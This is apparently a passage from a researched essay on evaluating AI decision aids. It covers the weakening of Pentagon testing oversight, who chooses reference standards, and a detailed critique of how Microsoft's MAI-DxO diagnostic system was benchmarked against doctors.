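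Some remaining staff told GAO that they now oversaw programmes in fields they did not know well. Such officials will probably find it harder to challenge a programme's own definition of success. Oversight of fast-track programmes is particularly lacking. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's list, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

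The cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office may matter less than critics fear. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the armed services still run their own tests. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. For decision aids, however, much of an independent tester's value lies in giving a second opinion on what counts as good advice.

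Outsiders have also found it harder to access the office's conclusions. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. POGO quotes the official explanation that this was "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". In mid-August, anyone who knew the files' web addresses could still open them. Officials had already cleared these reports for the public, though an enemy could learn something from a list of a weapon's faults.

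### Insiders and outsiders

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing the standard themselves. They know what the system is for, they hold the data, and they can often tell a real error from a badly labelled case. An outsider may choose an unsuitable standard, such as one based on another country's guidelines.

Several standards are usually defensible, so a developer can choose the most flattering one without falsifying anything. Such choices greatly affected the scores of Watson in Bengaluru and of Epic's first sepsis model.

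Outsiders have less reason to favour the system, but they can have interests of their own. A specialist may not welcome evidence that software gives better advice, and a researcher may get more attention for exposing a failure than for confirming a success.

Outsiders also depend on others for access to evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, manages the Pentagon's store of raw test data. When work on its contract stopped during the 2025 reorganisation, DOT&E's staff kept their legal independence but struggled to get at much of the data for about two months. To prevent a similar problem with developers, the AI manual has test organisations seek access to data and models through the purchase contract.

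DOT&E now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Testers would get involved earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix, and would use contractors' results as well as their own. However, more of the evidence would come from tests the contractor designed. An independent evaluator can reanalyse those results, but can't use them to assess situations the contractor didn't test.

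### What the people affected can decide

Patients can say which outcomes matter to them, even though they usually can't judge which antibiotic will kill a bacterium, and their views have changed what trials measure. In 2002 patients joined a meeting of OMERACT, an international group that recommends outcomes for arthritis trials. They described fatigue, which the standard set of measures left out, as one of the worst parts of rheumatoid arthritis. OMERACT later recommended that trials measure it. A drug that relieved pain but left people exhausted would now look worse than before, even though the patients did not grade individual treatments.

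Patients have had less influence on the standards for medical AI. The FDA's patient advisory committee has met to discuss AI in medical devices, but it only gives advice. DECIDE-AI asks authors to report how patients took part in a study, but they can comply by reporting that no patients did. The few patients who do take part may also be healthier, better educated or more enthusiastic about technology than other patients.

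Soldiers have a clearer role, because operational tests need them to use the equipment. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A crew might report that a tool gives sound advice but delivers it during a radio call, a problem a validity score would not measure. The AI manual also requires testers to assess whether users can predict what a system will do and notice when it goes wrong. But soldiers in a test rate the tool they are given, and someone else has usually decided what counts as a good plan.

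Nobody can ask the civilians near a future target how much danger a strike plan may put them in. Commanders and lawyers decide that for them, within the laws of war. If a trial team leaves harm to civilians out of its scoring, a plan that endangers them will score as well as one that does not.

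## What does a trial's result show about the system's ability?

A system that scores 90% in a trial has matched the trial's reference standard on nine out of ten cases in that trial. Developers, buyers and journalists usually want to claim more than this, for example that the system is as good as an expert or that it will help patients, but bigger claims need more evidence.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

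| Claim | Evidence it needs | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The system agrees with these experts | Experts who answered without seeing its advice, and the rate at which they agree with one another | That the experts or the system are right |
| Graders prefer its advice | Blind ratings by specialists with no stake in the system | That the preferred advice is correct more often |
| It is right more often than comparable people | The same cases and information for both sides, and a standard that neither side produced | That it surpasses specialists, or that people would do better with its help |
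| People decide better with it | Random assignment to work with or without it, and blind grading of their decisions | That patients recover more often |
| Those affected fare better | Outcomes in randomised groups large enough to show a difference | That any particular piece of advice was right, or that another hospital would benefit as much |

Judges' preferences are weak evidence of a system's accuracy, even when the blinding works. In *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, judges read diagnostic reasoning by doctors and by CaBot, an AI agent that diagnoses complex conditions. They correctly identified the source only 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain their ratings, since they so often mistook the machine for a person. But a system that writes this convincingly might also get high ratings for a wrong diagnosis.

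A trial can establish a stronger claim about a system without first establishing the weaker ones. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and an aid in only 70, but the aid is right in 12 of the doctor's 20 mistakes. If she could always tell when to follow it, she would be right in 92 cases. If she followed it every time, she would be right in 70. The accuracy of the doctor and the aid working separately doesn't show whether her result with the aid would be closer to 92 or to 70.

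Better decisions may also fail to visibly improve outcomes, as in the 2026 trial in Nairobi. A trial that measures outcomes may not show which part of a system helped, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) stops at the right point. It reports that OpenAI's o1 model consistently beat physicians on hard diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, and still advises doctors to treat such models as adjuncts until someone has tested them prospectively.

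### Turning an article into a patient

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the best-known recent system to beat doctors at diagnosis. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), King and Nori announced that the system had solved up to 85% of a set of very hard cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". A peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, used newer models and a different comparison.

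*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), dating from 2017 to 2025, into step-by-step encounters. NEJM publishes these detailed accounts of puzzling patients for teaching. A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, but an ordinary test would skip those decisions by giving the system the whole account and asking for the diagnosis.

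Each encounter opens with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the full article and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. It answers a request for a "complete blood count" but not one for "blood work", which is too vague.

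Many requests were for tests that the real patient never had. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this revealed that the test had played no part in reaching the diagnosis, and it discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry that the original doctors had not followed. Nori and colleagues then had the Gatekeeper generate a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

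Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided together that none had leaked the diagnosis. With no leaks in 508 replies, the true leak rate is probably below 0.6%. The doctors in the study made about 14 requests per case, so even a 0.6% rate would mean a leak in only about one case in 13. A leak could help a doctor as easily as an AI system.

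The invented test results may be a bigger weakness. The Gatekeeper had access to the final diagnosis when it generated them, so they probably counted against wrong diagnoses more reliably than real results do. Real scans turn up harmless cysts, and real blood tests give false positives. Ordering many tests may therefore cause less confusion in this simulator than it would in a hospital.

### How the system works and who marks it

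MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks up to three tests per round, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper. For months a patient had suffered falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own proposed a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

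In the 2025 study, another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored each final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale that physicians had written. A 4 meant that the core disease was right but a minor detail was missing or slightly off, so treatment would stay largely the same. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

The judge was therefore the same model that MAI-DxO ran on in the main results, which risks circularity. But the judge was given the published answer, and Nori and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of Microsoft's own physicians, who independently graded 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from human doctors. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. So at most one verdict was too generous, and favouritism can't account for much of a 65-point lead.

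Agreement between the judge and the physicians (kappa) was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the human ones. Most of MAI-DxO's answers were correct, which tends to lower kappa, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was worse at marking them.

### What the correct diagnosis settles

The published answer to a case shows whether the system's final diagnosis, which is a prediction, was right, but it cannot show whether each test the system recommended along the way was worth ordering. In the scurvy case, the answer proves that GPT-5's conclusion was wrong, but not that the nerve tests were a mistake, because a patient who keeps falling over may well have something wrong with his nerves. The vitamin C test looks obvious only to someone who already knows about the scurvy.

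A system may get the diagnosis right by ordering every test. Nori and colleagues partly addressed this problem by counting costs. They charged $300 for each visit and priced the tests from a large American health system's 2023 list, so a system that ordered everything would run up a large bill.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
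| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The version of MAI-DxO with a spending limit spent less on tests than the doctors did and was still right about four times as often, so spending more on tests does not explain why it beat them.

The price of a test is a poor measure of whether a patient should have it. Suppose that in 100 similar patients, a biopsy would find five treatable cancers and seriously injure one person. Whether to do it depends on how much an earlier diagnosis would help and how bad the injury would be, and the price affects neither. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their price-based measure leaves out risk, discomfort and delay. A trial team could have specialists review each test order without knowing the final diagnosis, but the result would then depend again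 on a panel of experts who disagree.

The score also leaves out whatever comes after the diagnosis. Two systems that recognise the scurvy get the same mark, even if one would then treat it badly.

### The doctors in the comparison

The human participants in the 2025 study were 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same chat window and Gatekeeper as the machines. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search might have revealed the answer.

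The doctors were experienced, but not in this kind of work. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist and doesn't normally order the specialised tests that identify it. In the study, the doctors had no colleagues to ask and no patient to examine. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to finish as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

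The *Science* paper addressed the objection about tools by including doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches. They scored 36% on the hard cases, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for MAI-DxO (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). References therefore raised the doctors' score by more than half but closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

Another objection, raised in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, was that MAI-DxO might recognise rare diseases but miss common ones. Nori and colleagues had themselves written that they did not know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions. The *Science* paper therefore added more typical cases from an American emergency department database, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

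That is a good answer to the worry about common diseases, but the doctors' 47% is puzzling, because people would have noticed if emergency departments got more than half of their ordinary cases wrong. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the test, in which doctors work by text and must name one specific disease. In a real emergency department, doctors often need only to rule out the dangerous possibilities and decide who needs a bed. Hospital records are also a weaker standard than NEJM cases, because the recorded diagnosis may only be what the treating doctors believed when the patient left.

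The hard cases also cannot be used to measure false alarms. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so a system would lose no points for suspecting rare diseases in every patient. Suppose that one in 1,000 tired patients at a clinic has a rare disease, and that a system wrongly diagnoses a rare disease in 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case and could still score 83% on the NEJM cases.

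The objection about specialists is unresolved. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams from several departments usually handle such complex cases, and that the 2026 comparison did not include them. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or an entire hospital.

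This explains why the generalists did badly, and it is a fair argument that one system that broad would be useful, particularly where specialists are few. It does not support the claim that the system surpasses experts, because the experts on each disease never took the test. A future trial could let each generalist refer a case once, to a specialist of their choice, and score the pair as one participant.

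The headline figure also depends on the comparison chosen. MAI-DxO was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without references on the hard cases, 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references, and 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on emergency cases. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, used the 2.3 figure and specified "general physicians", which is more informative than the "experienced physicians" of Microsoft's 2025 announcement.

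### The best system against the average person

The 85.5% in the 2025 study is the score of the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, while the 19.9% is the average for 21 doctors, the best of whom scored 41%. Luck probably explains some of that 41%, since if all 21 doctors were equally skilled and each had about 36 cases, the highest score would still be about 33% on average. Even so, comparing the best version with the best doctor shrinks the gap from 66 points to about 45, which is still very large. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 49.3%, also higher than the best doctor.

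The version that scored 85.5% also pooled several independent attempts at each case, and a further panel chose the final diagnosis. Each doctor had one attempt. If five doctors each had a 20% chance of solving a case, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would solve it 67% of the time. Real doctors would do worse, because they tend to miss the same cases and somebody would still have to recognise the right answer. Even so, it would be fairer to compare the group of simulated panels with a group of doctors and a chairperson.

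The US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment had the same imbalance, because it compared the best tool's plans with all the human plans. The task was also narrow. Breaking Defense notes that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force team's framework, so a tool's better performance at this step does not show that it is better at planning as a whole.

Most of a system's score can also come from just one of its parts. In 2025, o3 alone scored 78.6%, and adding the five simulated doctors without a spending limit raised that by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The simulated doctors did cut the cost of tests by 40%, however, and they improved weaker models' accuracy more. IT之家 reports the same pattern in the 2026 data, with much of the improvement coming from stronger underlying models. A hospital that used MAI-DxO's instructions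 with a cheaper model could not assume that it would get 83%.

### When the score is too low

A flawed standard for what counts as correct can make a system look better than it is, but it can also make a good system look worse.

MAI-DxO's judge was too strict in four of its five disagreements with the physicians. Its scale also gave only 3 points, which counted as wrong, to an answer that added an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. This prevents a system from getting credit for listing ten diseases when only one is right. But if a patient had two illnesses and the article discussed only one, a system that found both would be marked wrong.

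Some published diagnoses may be wrong. Suppose 10% of them are, and a system gives the true diagnosis in 90% of cases and a doctor in 40%. When the answer can be any disease, the system and the doctor will hardly ever match a wrong published diagnosis unless they were misled in the same way. Scored against the published diagnoses, the system therefore gets about 81% and the doctor 36%. These errors lower both scores and narrow the gap between them from 50 points to 45.

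A single published answer per case can't show how often this happens. Elangovan and colleagues stress that collecting only one opinion leaves disagreement among experts unmeasured and doesn't show that they would all agree. Many NEJM diagnoses are much more secure than one doctor's opinion because a laboratory or tissue finding supports them, but a trial team could still have specialists recheck a sample of the diagnoses.

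An answer key can inflate a system's score if the system was trained on it. A model trained on the NEJM article might reproduce the diagnosis, including any error in it. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the 56 newest cases until they had finished the design. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. But later models may have been trained on those articles too, so each new model needs new cases. This includes GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which IT之家 names as the best performers in the *Science* study.

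A small trial can make a system look better or worse than it is. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that someone who answers ten yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of scoring 80% or more, and that with 100 cases the chance is practically zero. An expert who is right 90% of the time will score below 80% on about 7% of ten-case tests.

### From the simulator to the hospital

The MAI-DxO studies support one of the five claims, that the system is right more often than comparable people, if "comparable" means generalists working alone by text. The system's lead is so large that none of the weaknesses above is likely to reverse it. The studies did not test whether doctors diagnose better with MAI-DxO's help. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish effects on patient outcomes.

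Microsoft titled its October announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and 박 quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calling the result an important step towards that goal. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that a group of researchers considers current benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence. They want standardised tests built around realistic clinical tasks before hospitals deploy such systems.

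Microsoft is working on a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study could support the stronger claims if it randomly assigns doctors or patients to use the system and tracks what happens to the patients. If it only compares the system's diagnoses with the doctors', it will test the present claim again in a more realistic setting, which would also be useful.

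### A model results statement

A reader can judge a score properly only if the report names the standard, the graders, how far they agreed, the comparison group and the exact claim. All of this fits in one paragraph. For the 2025 study of MAI-DxO, it could read:

On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which combined several runs of OpenAI's o3, matched the published diagnosis 85.5% of the time. o3 also graded the answers. Microsoft physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half of them from human doctors, and disagreed with o3 on five. Twenty-one general doctors, working alone by text chat without reference works, averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases, and the best scored 41%. These results support the claim that MAI-DxO identifies the disease in difficult published cases more often than generalists do under these conditions. The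 trial did not include specialists, healthy patients or doctors who had the system's help, and it did not measure whether each test was worth ordering or whether patients would fare better.
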